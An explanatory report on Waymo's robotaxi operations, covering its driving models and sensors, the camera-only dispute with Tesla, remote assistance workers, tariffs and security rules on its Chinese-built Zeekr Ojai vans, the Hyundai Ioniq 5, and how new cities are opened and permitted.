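The researchers didn't present EMMA as ready for the road. It handled three-dimensional space poorly without lidar or radar, needed more computing power than conventional models and was expensive to test in realistic simulation. They also measured how far its planned path was from the human driver's, which is only loosely related to safety, because a half-meter difference may be harmless in an empty lane but fatal next to a bicycle. EMMA is best understood as a step toward the driving VLM, which now contributes to Waymo's driving decisions but doesn't make them alone.

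Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether prediction improves reliably with more data and computing power, as language models have. Their data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human drivers. The average speed was about 12.5 mph, so the data must come mostly from city streets. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

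The error fell along a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in training computation reduced it by roughly the same proportion. As computation (C) increased, the ideal model size grew faster than the ideal dataset. Model size grew as C^0.63 and the number of examples as C^0.44, so ten times the computation called for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the ideal model was about one-fiftieth the size of the ideal language model, which helps Waymo because a small model is easier to run in a car.

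The researchers also tested the models in closed-loop simulation. They counted a 30-second scenario as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell similarly as training computation rose. This is encouraging because earlier studies had often found that better predictions didn't lead to better driving. But the count combines collisions with harmless hesitation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was in safety.

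The improvement also seemed to be leveling off, since a curve that flattens toward a minimum error fitted the results better than a pure power law. The researchers couldn't tell whether people's behavior is unpredictable beyond that point or whether the limit came from their data. If people are that unpredictable, larger models alone won't show whether the cyclist is going to stop, and the car will have to leave room for both possibilities.

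### The fifth and sixth generations

The I-Paces use the fifth-generation Waymo Driver and the Ojais use the sixth, which Waymo also plans to put in Hyundai's Ioniq 5. Waymo presented the sixth generation's sensors in August 2024 (Waymo, 2024), and cars with them began driving without safety drivers in February 2026. In August 2026, Waymo opened the Ojais to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026).

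| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

The counts come from Electrek, which puts the reduction at 42 percent. Nearly all of it is in cameras. The new cameras have 17 megapixels, so each captures more detail and the car needs fewer. Waymo says they outperform the old set and handle a wider range of brightness, which should help when headlights shine on a dark street. The sensors cover the area up to 500 meters around the car, a distance it would travel in about 17 seconds at 65 mph.

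Waymo says the sixth generation costs much less than the previous one, but it hasn't published a price for either. This is plausible because the car has fewer sensors and lidar has become cheaper as more carmakers use it. Waymo has also moved work from separate components onto its own chips. It says the new cameras cost no more than ordinary automotive ones.

The newer system should also work in a wider range of weather. Waymo designed it for extreme winter conditions, with built-in sensor cleaning and radar software that performs better in rain and snow. This is still mostly a design goal, because Waymo has built its service largely in warm places. The first good evidence from regular service in snow will probably come from Denver.

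### The dispute with Tesla over cameras

Tesla's robotaxis drive with cameras alone. The company began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and dropped short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade chief executive Elon Musk to keep the radar (Electrek, 2025).

Musk has made two arguments against Waymo's approach. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2019 he called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on such expensive, unnecessary sensors was doomed. In August 2025 he argued that extra sensors also make a car less safe. Stocktwits quotes him asking which sensor wins if lidar or radar conflicts with the cameras. For example, if radar detects an obstacle that isn't there, a car that relies on it may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end crash.

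In the summer of 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov answered the cost argument against lidar by saying that each generation of Waymo's hardware has been drastically cheaper than the last, so today's lidar price has "a fairly short shelf life" (Electrek, 2026). He accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for a car that only has to drive about as well as a person. But he says a camera-only system improves quickly at first and then stops improving well before it's safe enough to drive alone, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. A leaf stuck to a camera also matters less when lidar and radar cover the same area.

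The cost argument against lidar has weakened as lidar prices have fallen. Conflicting sensor readings are a real engineering problem, but that doesn't mean fewer sensors are safer. Waymo's software combines the measurements before it decides what is there, instead of choosing between separate conclusions from each sensor. A radar echo that neither the cameras nor lidar support can count for less in fog than in clear daylight. A camera-only car avoids conflicts between sensor types, but it also loses information that could reveal a camera's mistake.

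Musk has also conceded that pets are hard to see at night and that this limits Tesla's robotaxi service, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should do better than cameras at night, though better cameras might narrow the gap.

Waymo also hasn't proved that cars with only cameras will never drive without a person. Its record shows only that cars with three types of sensor can. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expects camera-only cars to struggle in the near term but thinks they could eventually be safer than human drivers. Tesla is gaining experience too. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin during one week in October 2026, although Waymo's drove seven times as many nationally.

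Mileage doesn't show which cars are safer. Thirumalai told Fortune in 2025 that nobody could compare the two systems statistically, because comparable safety figures didn't exist. Even such figures wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in their maps, software and testing. For now the evidence favors Waymo's choice for a service that has to run at night and in bad weather, but it's unclear whether the extra sensors will always be necessary.

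### What remote assistance workers can do

McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, explained in a February letter to Senator Edward Markey when a car contacts a remote assistance worker. The software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. Some requests have nothing to do with traffic, such as checking whether the car is clean or whether someone is still inside. Nobody watches the cars continuously. Each request goes to an available worker with the right training, who typically handles it in seconds and can then help another car.

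The worker sees live camera images and other sensor data from the car. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) gives the example of a construction zone where several knocked-over cones make it unclear which lane is closed. The worker might report that the left lane is open. The software compares this with what the sensors detect and can go ahead, ask again or stay put.

Workers can also suggest a path around an obstacle, but they can't steer, brake or accelerate. The software always handles collision avoidance, because a person joining by video link would be too late to help. In the left turn, a worker might suggest a way past a truck blocking the street beyond the intersection, but wouldn't decide whether the car could clear the cyclist. McNamara describes a similar real case in which a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter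 it.

The rule against moving the car remotely has one exception. If a car has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it reaches the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla's remote operators, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Miller writes that Baidu's Apollo Go and another Chinese company, WeRide, also use remote driving.

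If no worker answers, the software keeps working on the problem with the information it has. McNamara says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker replies. If the connection fails, the car can continue driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

Even when a car stops safely, it can get in other people's way. During a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car got stuck and blocked an ambulance until a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

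### Where the workers are

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars. McNamara told the Senate that they worked in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half in each country. A team based entirely in the United States handles the most difficult work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police.

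Markey's office objected to Waymo's use of overseas staff. It found that none of the other six companies it questioned had overseas staff, and that Waymo's workers in the Philippines needed a local driver's license but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in American road rules and retrains everyone every six months. It also had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit the program in 2025, and the audit found that its practices followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

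The office also criticized the delay in transmission. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad. In 250 milliseconds, a cyclist at 15 mph travels about five and a half feet. That would matter a great deal if someone were steering the car from Manila, but a remote assistance worker takes seconds to look at the scene and reply, during which the cyclist travels much farther. Wherever the worker is, the software protects the cyclist by checking the advice against live sensor data. The license question seems more serious, because a worker who misunderstands a local traffic rule can give bad advice even with no delay.

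### How often the cars get help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their workers step in. McNamara called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive.

Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California's data for the third quarter of 2026. That is about 1,760 a day, or one every 206 miles. Bloomberg's estimates put at least 2,150 cars in the state, so the average car had less than one such stop a day.

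The rate per mile is the better measure because it doesn't depend on how many of the miles are empty. It was also 4.9 in the second quarter. The rate per ride rose from roughly 3.3 to 4 per 100 over the same period, only because the cars drove more empty miles for each ride. If stops are equally common with and without a passenger, the average 4.25-mile trip has about a 2 percent chance of including a stop.

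McNamara said in February that requests per mile had fallen substantially and that Waymo expected them to keep falling. The flat rate of stops in California doesn't support that forecast, but it covers only two quarters, and a stop isn't the same as a request.

There are probably far more requests than stops. Even if the rest of the country had as many stops as California, for a total of about 3,500 a day, 70 people on duty around the clock would each handle only about two an hour. Waymo would hardly need that many people for conversations that last seconds. Most of their work probably consists of requests that the car resolves while moving, along with routine checks and the occasional long incident. The rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles therefore counts only the times a car needed help badly enough to stop, and understates how often people are involved.

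### Whether the service counts as autonomous

Markey's office argues that frequent help undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a worker who tells the car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without touching a steering wheel. He suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it's getting help. Miller, by contrast, regards asking for help as good design, because a car that asks when it's uncertain is safer than one that guesses, and human taxi drivers call their dispatchers too.

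Level 2 describes Waymo's service poorly, because its workers don't watch the road constantly and can't brake. A car that loses its connection and pulls over safely by itself is doing what Level 4 requires. Markey's office treats this practice as evidence that the cars depend on people, and they do depend on people to finish some trips.

Koopman's underlying point is harder to dismiss. Waymo stresses that its software can reject bad advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. In that case, whether the car obeyed a safety law depended on the worker's judgment, because the software didn't correct the mistake.

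"Autonomous" is a fair description of how the cars drive, since they cover about 200 miles between stops for help and avoid collisions without human help. It's less accurate for the service as a whole, which couldn't run in its present form without people on call day and night. Koopman thinks it matters more whether the cars and their remote helpers are safe enough together. Waymo's crash record measures the two together because it includes the trips on which people helped.

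## The Chinese-built minivan and its tariffs

Jaguar no longer makes the I-Pace, and Waymo's supply of new ones has run out. Jaguar delivered the last ones to Waymo in early 2025, according to Waymo's May 2025 blog post *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing*. At the time, Waymo planned to equip the rest of its I-Paces by the end of 2026, which would give it about 3,500 cars.

Waymo has probably equipped nearly all of its I-Paces. Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* put their number at roughly 3,700 in August 2026, and the June recall covered 3,871 cars with the I-Pace's fifth-generation system. Both figures exceed the 3,500 or so in Waymo's plan. Waymo will need other models to expand the fleet further and to replace I-Paces that wear out or crash. It has chosen the Ojai, which is already carrying passengers, and Hyundai's Ioniq 5, which is due later.

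### A van designed as a taxi

Zeekr designed the Ojai's body in Sweden and builds the van in China. It uses the SEA-M platform, a set of underbody parts from Zeekr's parent, Geely, that several models can share. Waymo called the van the Zeekr RT in 2025, and its designation in China is CM1e. 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026) describes the Zeekr Mix as its equivalent on the Chinese market.

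Waymo and Geely announced their partnership in 2021, three years before the United States raised its duty on Chinese electric vehicles to 100 percent. By then, Waymo had spent years on a van designed for its needs, and no other manufacturer had such a van ready. This history explains Waymo's choice of the van better than any calculation from 2026.

Zeekr designed the Ojai for passengers in the back, whereas the I-Pace is a private car with taxi equipment added. The Ojai has a flat floor, a low step and wide sliding doors on both sides. These should help anyone with luggage, a child or stiff knees, and a sliding door can't swing out in front of a cyclist. Passengers get more legroom and headroom than in the I-Pace, along with grab bars, charging ports, braille labels and three screens that control the music and climate and show the route. They can also talk to Gemini.

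Waymo began offering free early-access rides in the Ojai on May 28, 2026, and opened the van to everyone in its first three cities on August 19. Passengers can't yet request an Ojai, but the app may assign them one if it is nearby. Waymo says it will eventually let them choose between the two models. Select riders in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas were due to get access next.

### From the port to Mesa

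The vans enter the country through the Port of Los Angeles with no self-driving system and no equipment for sending or receiving data. Waymo then takes them to a 239,000-square-foot plant in Mesa, near Phoenix, which it runs with the car-parts manufacturer Magna. Workers there install the sixth-generation sensors, the computer that runs the driving software, and Waymo's communications equipment. Waymo keeps Zeekr's body, battery and cabin.

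Waymo's description of this work as American manufacturing is fair for the driving system, which it designs and assembles in the United States, but the rest of the vehicle arrives as a finished Chinese van. The distinction matters because Waymo pays import duty on the van, while the security rule mostly concerns what it adds later.

Once the equipment is installed, Waymo has to test the whole system before the car can carry passengers. It says it has shortened this stage considerably. A car assigned to Phoenix can drive itself out of the plant and pick up its first passenger within 30 minutes, and a car for another city can start within hours of reaching its depot. These figures are from May 2025 and describe I-Paces, so the Ojai may take longer.

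Waymo says the plant will be able to build tens of thousands of vehicles a year at full capacity, after it adds an automated assembly line, but hasn't said when it will reach that capacity. In the same post, Waymo said it expected to start equipping Zeekrs in 2025, but it did not open them to all passengers until August 2026. To meet Waymo's fleet target for 2027, the plant would have to produce about 1,000 vehicles a month.

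### How many Ojais there are

The import figures come from bills of lading, documents in which a shipping line records a cargo and the parties to it. ImportGenius, which sells data from these records, found that more than 3,200 of the vans had arrived since 2024, more than 2,600 of them in 2026. Forbes published the count in early August, and Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* repeated it.

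凤凰网 notes that the bills of lading don't name Waymo as the recipient. The report attributes the vans to Waymo because Zeekr has no other partner in the United States. That inference seems safe, since Zeekr sells no cars to the American public and hundreds of the vans have turned up at Waymo's plant.

Far fewer of the minivans were carrying passengers. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reported about 300 in commercial service on August 20. Earlier that month, Carscoops had quoted Waymo's figure of "more than 100". Counts at the Mesa plant also vary. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis* reports over 500 vehicles there in August, while Electrek reports nearly 1,000, hundreds of them ready to deploy.

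| Where the vans were, August 2026 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Imported since 2024 | more than 3,200 | Carscoops |
| Imported in 2026 | more than 2,600 | Carscoops |
| At the Mesa plant | nearly 1,000 | Electrek |
| In commercial service | about 300 | ChinaTechNews |

That leaves around 1,900 vans that were neither at Mesa nor in service. Some were presumably in storage, and others were testing in cities where the Ojai hadn't entered service. By the second half of September, more could drive without a person. The November recall covered 4,488 cars of both generations, and subtracting the 3,700 to 3,871 I-Paces leaves roughly 600 to 800 Ojais.

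Vans were arriving much faster than Waymo could put them to work. Imports averaged about 370 a month over the first seven months of 2026, although 凤凰网 puts the figure at about 300. Punjabi Jagran's *Google ਦੀ ਰੋਬੋਟੈਕਸੀ* (2026) cites unnamed reports that the total could reach 5,100 by the end of the year. That is weak evidence on its own, but another five months at 370 would bring the total to almost exactly that number.

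Waymo should have enough vans to reach its target of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. The I-Paces and the vans imported by August came to about 7,000, and even at 300 a month, later imports would bring the total past 8,000. To meet the target, Waymo would have to equip, test and find work for more than 3,000 Ojais in the last few months of the year.

Before the imports became public, people in the industry had expected the tariff to limit Waymo to about 1,000 of the vans, according to 凤凰网.

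### Which duties apply

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) puts the tariff at 102.5 percent, while Electrek and Carscoops put it at 127.5 percent. Much of the coverage relies on the same Forbes article, so counting outlets doesn't show which rate is correct. AutoTechInsight attributes the lower rate to Forbes and Carscoops attributes the higher one to it, so Forbes may have corrected its figure after publication.

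The difference is a single duty of 25 percent. Three separate duties are involved, each with its own legal basis:

| Duty | Rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car duty | 2.5% | Passenger cars from countries without a trade deal |
| Section 301 duty | 100% | Electric vehicles from China |
| Section 232 duty | 25% | Imported cars generally, since April 3, 2025 |
| Total | 127.5% | |

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the government respond to what it considers unfair trade practices. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The two have different purposes, so an importer can owe tariffs under both on the same vehicle.

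According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Automotive Tariffs* (2025), updated that September, the 25 percent duty is added to the ordinary duty and any Section 301 duty unless a country has agreed otherwise with the United States. The briefing describes lower rates for cars from Britain, the European Union and Japan, and a reported one for South Korea, but none for China. The trade lawyer Kagan (2025) notes in *Tariff Update* that the official list of products subject to the 25 percent duty includes minivans.

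The duties add together because the government charges each one on the van's declared value. If it charged each one on that value plus any earlier duties, the total would be about 156 percent, a figure that no report gives.

The 102.5 percent rate is therefore out of date. It applied to vans that arrived between late September 2024, when the Section 301 duty on Chinese electric vehicles rose to 100 percent, and early April 2025, so it did not cover the 2,600 vans that arrived in 2026.

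For September 2026, 127.5 percent is the best-supported figure, though the evidence is incomplete. The congressional briefing is a year older and doesn't state the Section 301 rate for electric cars. *EV Import Tariffs* (2026), an online guide, lists the 100 percent duty separately from the 2.5 percent duty, but it is much less authoritative than a government text.

In September 2025, cars from China also owed a duty that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. That duty would have raised the total above 127.5 percent. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law doesn't authorize tariffs, which would explain why the reports from August 2026 leave the duty out.

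### What an Ojai costs

Import declarations list the van's value at around $38,000, according to Carscoops. The landed cost is that value plus the duty. Forbes added an estimated $25,000 to the landed cost for the sixth-generation hardware and software.

| | At 102.5% | At 127.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Declared value | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Duty | $38,950 | $48,450 |
| Landed cost | $76,950 | $86,450 |
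| Driving system | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $101,950 | $111,450 |

At either rate, Waymo pays more in duty than for the van itself. The two rates differ by $9,500 a vehicle, or about 9 percent of the total cost. At the higher rate, duty on the 2,600 vans imported in 2026 comes to about $126 million.

The declared value is the most reliable of these inputs because it comes from customs paperwork, and importers risk penalties for declaring a false value. It's also close to the model's retail price in China, about $39,000. But the retail price includes a dealer's margin and communications equipment that Waymo's vans lack, so a slightly lower declared value would have been less surprising. The declared value is also an approximation for the whole series of imports, and individual shipments may differ.

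The cost of the driving system is much less certain. Forbes's $25,000 is an outside estimate. Electrek writes that Waymo has put the hardware at under $20,000, but doesn't say when or where Waymo gave that figure, and Waymo hasn't published a price. The figures may be compatible, because the Forbes estimate includes software. With a $20,000 system, an Ojai would cost about $106,000.

Both totals exclude the costs of shipping across the Pacific, the work at Mesa, testing, and the years of developing the van with Zeekr. The actual cost per vehicle is therefore probably above $111,000, perhaps well above it while the plant is producing only a few hundred Ojais.

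The Ojai is usually compared with the I-Pace, which press estimates put at $200,000 or more with its equipment. This is the least reliable of these figures, because it's a round number and Waymo has never published what it paid Jaguar or what the fifth-generation system cost. If it's roughly right, an Ojai costs a little over half as much. For Electrek's "less than half" to be correct, an I-Pace would have to cost more than about $213,000, even using the lower estimate for the sixth-generation hardware.

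The Ojai's cost advantage doesn't depend much on the tariff rate. With the $25,000 system, the duty would have to reach about 360 percent before an Ojai cost $200,000. Even if the van were worth $76,000, twice its declared value, the total with a 127.5 percent duty would be just under $198,000. Only a large error in the estimate for the I-Pace could reverse this.

But a car built in the United States is a more useful cost comparison than the I-Pace, which Waymo can no longer choose.

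### The rule on Chinese technology in cars

A separate federal rule could keep a vehicle like the Ojai out of the country even if Waymo paid the tariffs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the rule in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The government worries that a hostile state could use a car's connections to collect data or control it remotely.

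The rule applies to connected vehicles, which exchange data with other devices or networks by cellular, satellite or other radio links. It covers companies under the ownership, control or direction of China or Russia. eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the text in the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains these bans:

| Banned activity | Starts with |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling connected vehicles that contain connectivity or self-driving software from such companies | Model year 2027 |
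| Sale of connected vehicles by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, even if the technology comes from elsewhere | Model year 2027 |
| Commercial services by those manufacturers using self-driving vehicles | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware from such companies | Model year 2030 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives January 1, 2029 as the starting date for hardware without a model year. Model years run ahead of the calendar, so carmakers were already selling 2027 models in the autumn of 2026.

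The self-driving part of the rule covers only systems that can do all of the driving, so it does not apply to ordinary driver-assistance systems, although Electrek describes the rule as a ban on Chinese hardware and software for connectivity and driver assistance. The hardware ban is limited to parts that communicate by radio, such as cellular modems and antennas, and specifically excludes lidar, radar and cameras. The rule does not prevent companies from importing a Chinese body, battery or seat.

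Waymo says it complies by importing the vans without Chinese connectivity equipment or sensors and installing its own system in Mesa. The rule's definitions support this approach, because a van that can't communicate isn't a connected vehicle and installing a self-driving system counts as part of manufacturing. On that reading, the van becomes a complete connected vehicle only in Arizona, and its manufacturer is Waymo, an American company.

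Waymo has also gone further than it currently needs to by leaving Chinese modems and the software that runs them out of its vans from the start. The modems would be legal until model year 2030, although most of the software would be banned from model year 2027. Leaving out both saves Waymo from redesigning the van later and gives it a simpler answer to critics.

Some Chinese code could legally remain because the rule excludes firmware, which is software written for a specific device mainly to control that device. Brakes, steering and batteries all depend on firmware, and the Ojai's presumably came with the van. Without a radio of its own, this firmware could send data out only through Waymo's equipment, which makes spying or remote control much harder, but it could still contain a hidden fault.

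The text is less clear on whether Waymo's service counts as selling vehicles. The software ban covers importing and selling vehicles, and the definition of a sale includes distributing a new vehicle for "other commercial operations" at a price. Waymo keeps its cars and sells rides in them. It has to file the formal declarations that other manufacturers do only if this counts as a sale. Since Waymo says it uses its own software, the answer would affect its filing requirements more than the vans themselves.

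The rule also protects Waymo from competition. From model year 2027, Chinese operators such as Apollo Go and Pony.ai need special government permission to offer rides in the United States in self-driving cars they built or equipped themselves, even if every component is American.

### Whether older contracts are exempt

凤凰网 reports instead that the vans are legal because the rule exempts contracts signed before 2030 and Waymo's partnership with Geely dates from 2021.

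The rule contains no such exemption. The exemptions in section 791.308 depend on the vehicle's model year or, for some hardware, the date of import, so a 2021 contract does not exempt a model year 2027 van that contains banned software. The mistake may have come from the year 2030, which appears in that section as the first model year for the hardware ban.

Two exceptions could help an importer. The software ban doesn't cover components that existed before March 17, 2026, if no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or changes them after that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also authorize a banned transaction if the applicant reduces the risk enough. The bureau doesn't publish these decisions, so outsiders can't rule out that Waymo has an authorization, though Waymo shouldn't need one if its account of the vans is accurate.

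### Objections in Washington

Politicians were discussing the van well before it carried passengers. In May 2024, Elissa Slotkin, then a House member from Michigan, proposed a bill to create a formal security review of Chinese-made connected vehicles and write into law the Commerce Department's power to ban them. Fortune (2024) pointed out that this would be particularly serious for robotaxis, because Waymo was developing one with Zeekr. Eight months later, the Commerce Department's rule did much of what the bill proposed.

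In July 2026 the Senate was considering the Connected Vehicle Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would tighten the restrictions on Chinese vehicles. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill would need substantial revision before it could become law (Li 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

Part of the dispute is about how much Chinese ownership should disqualify a company. Reason's *A bill to crack down on Chinese cars could shut Mercedes-Benz out* (2026) warned that the bill could exclude the German carmaker. Two Chinese shareholders, the state-owned carmaker BAIC and Geely's founder, Li Shufu, each own nearly a tenth of Mercedes-Benz.

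The effect of a new law on Waymo would depend mainly on whether it restricted the vehicle itself or only its electronics. The Ojai is legal because the present rule treats the two separately. A ban on any vehicle from a Chinese manufacturer would stop the imports, however much equipment Waymo replaced. The damage would shrink with time because Waymo already had more than 3,200 vans in the country by August, but a ban on operating them would be far more serious.

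In *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, Fix (2026) makes the objection from outside Congress. Polestar is a Swedish brand controlled by Geely, and Fix thinks regulators should be able to explain why they treat Polestar and Waymo differently. Waymo replies that its American technology makes the vans secure, but Fix asks who is checking.

The rule probably explains the different treatment. A manufacturer under Chinese control can't sell connected cars from model year 2027 without special permission, even if it removes all the Chinese technology. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, so the ownership ban doesn't affect it. A Polestar and an Ojai could therefore contain equally little Chinese software but have a different legal status. This is consistent with the rule's text, but awkward for anyone who thinks the danger lies in the car rather than the company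 selling it.

Fix is right to ask about checking, because the system relies heavily on companies' own statements. A manufacturer that has to file a declaration certifies that its software doesn't come from a banned source and keeps its records for ten years. The bureau may verify the declaration, but the rule doesn't require it to, and an independent audit is usually voluntary. The deterrent is the penalty for a deliberate violation, which can be a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Waymo could answer much of the criticism by publishing an outside security audit of the Ojai, as it did for its remote assistance program.

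### The Hyundai Ioniq 5

The Ioniq 5 avoids most of these problems. Hyundai, a South Korean company, builds it near Savannah, Georgia, and Waymo will add the sixth-generation system at Mesa. The car owes no import duty, though Hyundai may pay duties on foreign parts. A stricter law on Chinese vehicles would also be much less of a threat, because Hyundai is not under Chinese control.

The Ioniq 5 should also be cheaper than the Ojai. Waymo hasn't published what it will pay, but an ordinary Ioniq 5 sells for well under $60,000, while the Ojai's landed cost is about $86,000. If the driving system costs the same in both, each Ioniq 5 would save Waymo at least $26,000. Without any duty, the Ojai would probably be cheaper, since its declared value is $38,000.

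Passengers may prefer the Ojai because the Ioniq 5 is a family car with hinged doors and a conventional cabin, and it lacks many of the features Zeekr designed for taxi use. Waymo could reasonably keep both, especially since it has already paid the duty on thousands of vans.

Hyundai says it plans to make "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5s for Waymo, Stumpf reported. A figure of 50,000 by 2028 has also circulated, but Hyundai's own wording is safer to rely on. Either number would make the Ioniq 5 much more common than the Ojai if Zeekr's imports stay near 300 or 400 a month.

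The timing is less certain than the size of the order. If the first Ioniq 5s join the fleet in December 2026, as FutureSearch expects, they will be too late to contribute much to that year's target. The Ojai began giving paid rides to the public about 15 months after Waymo announced the van's start at Mesa. The Ioniq 5 could be quicker because it uses the same driving system, which Waymo has now tested on public roads, but Waymo still has to adapt the software to how a different car brakes and turns. A similar delay starting in December 2026 would leave Waymo dependent on the imported vans throughout 2027.

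## How a city is opened, and the plan for Munich

Waymo opens a city in six stages, and the human specialist leaves the driver's seat about halfway through. The stages follow nearly the same order in every city, but the time they take varies.

| Stage | What controls the car | Who is aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | A person | A trained specialist |
| Supervised testing | The software | A trained specialist at the wheel |
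| Driverless testing | The software | Nobody |
| Employee rides | The software | Waymo staff, as passengers |
| Invited riders | The software | Customers from a waiting list |
| Open service | The software | Anyone with the app |

To map a city, people drive the cars repeatedly over the same streets while the sensors record lanes, curbs, signs and traffic lights. Londoners complained in June 2026 about the noise of Waymo cars driving back and forth to map the streets, according to Kirstaedter (2026) in *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich*.

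During supervised testing, a specialist takes over if the software gets something wrong. Engineers use this testing to learn what is unusual about a place. Munich, for instance, has trams, and at many German intersections without signs, the car coming from the right goes first.

Removing the person behind the wheel matters more for safety than any other step. Waymo makes that decision through a formal safety review, using criteria that it has published but also applies itself. The first driverless trips carry no passengers. Employees then ride to test what an empty car can't, such as whether a pickup spot is convenient. The waiting list comes next and keeps demand in line with the local fleet, which is usually small.

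Nashville, which opened in 2026, gives an idea of how long it takes to open a city. Insurance Journal's *Lyft, Waymo to Offer Driverless Rides in Nashville in 2026* (2025) dates the start of testing there to March 2025. In September 2025 Waymo still expected to begin driverless operation "in the coming months". The first public riders could use the service by April 2026, about 13 months after testing began, so the driverless tests and any employee rides took place in the seven months before that. Lyft's customers gained access later in the year.

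The last step took about six months in Houston. Waymo admitted the first public riders there in February 2026, as Charlotte Stories' *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Have Just Arrived in Charlotte* reported, and opened the service to everyone on August 20. San Antonio's first public riders started in the same week as Houston's, but the service there didn't open to everyone until October 14. San Diego and Tampa also opened fully that day, after only six weeks. Waymo probably moved faster in those two cities because it had more cars and more experience, but it hasn't explained the difference.

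Waymo goes through a smaller version of the same sequence at large airports. Automotive World's *Waymo wins approval for SF airport robotaxi service* reports that San Francisco's airport granted a permit with three phases: tests with a safety driver, driverless rides for Waymo and airport staff, then paid trips for the public.

In late 2025, Waymo aimed to open San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit during 2026 and had already begun supervised mapping in Detroit, according to Particle.news' *Waymo to Launch Robotaxis in San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit*. San Diego and Las Vegas opened in September, but Detroit, the only one of the three with hard winters, had not opened by the end of October.

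### Who gives permission in the United States

Federal safety standards cover how a car is built. Waymo's cars keep their steering wheels and pedals, so they don't need an exemption from the standards that assume a human driver. The states decide whether someone has to sit behind the wheel, and their rules differ widely.

California has the most demanding system of the states Waymo serves and requires permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive. It issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third, the deployment permit, for use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the cars as a passenger service and decides whether a company may carry the public and charge fares.

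A company can therefore drive empty cars around a California city, or give free rides, long before it can charge for them. Waymo did this in Los Angeles. By the time it got permission to charge there, more than 50,000 people were on its waiting list, according to Sumability's *Waymo Gets Green Light to Charge for Robotaxi Rides in LA*.

The CPUC's August 2026 decision, the largest so far, extended Waymo's right to charge fares to 18 counties. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that the decision widened the permitted territory around San Francisco and Los Angeles and added Sacramento and San Diego. The DMV had approved driverless operation in much of that territory in November 2025, about nine months before the CPUC's decision.

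Waymo began carrying public riders in San Diego within a month of the CPUC's decision, which suggests that the permit was the last thing holding up the launch. Sacramento got the same permission but had no service by the end of October. A permit sets the earliest possible launch date, and how much later Waymo launches depends on its supply of cars and its priorities.

California's cities can object to a launch but can't veto it. San Francisco's officials opposed round-the-clock paid service in 2023, and the CPUC approved it anyway by three votes to one.

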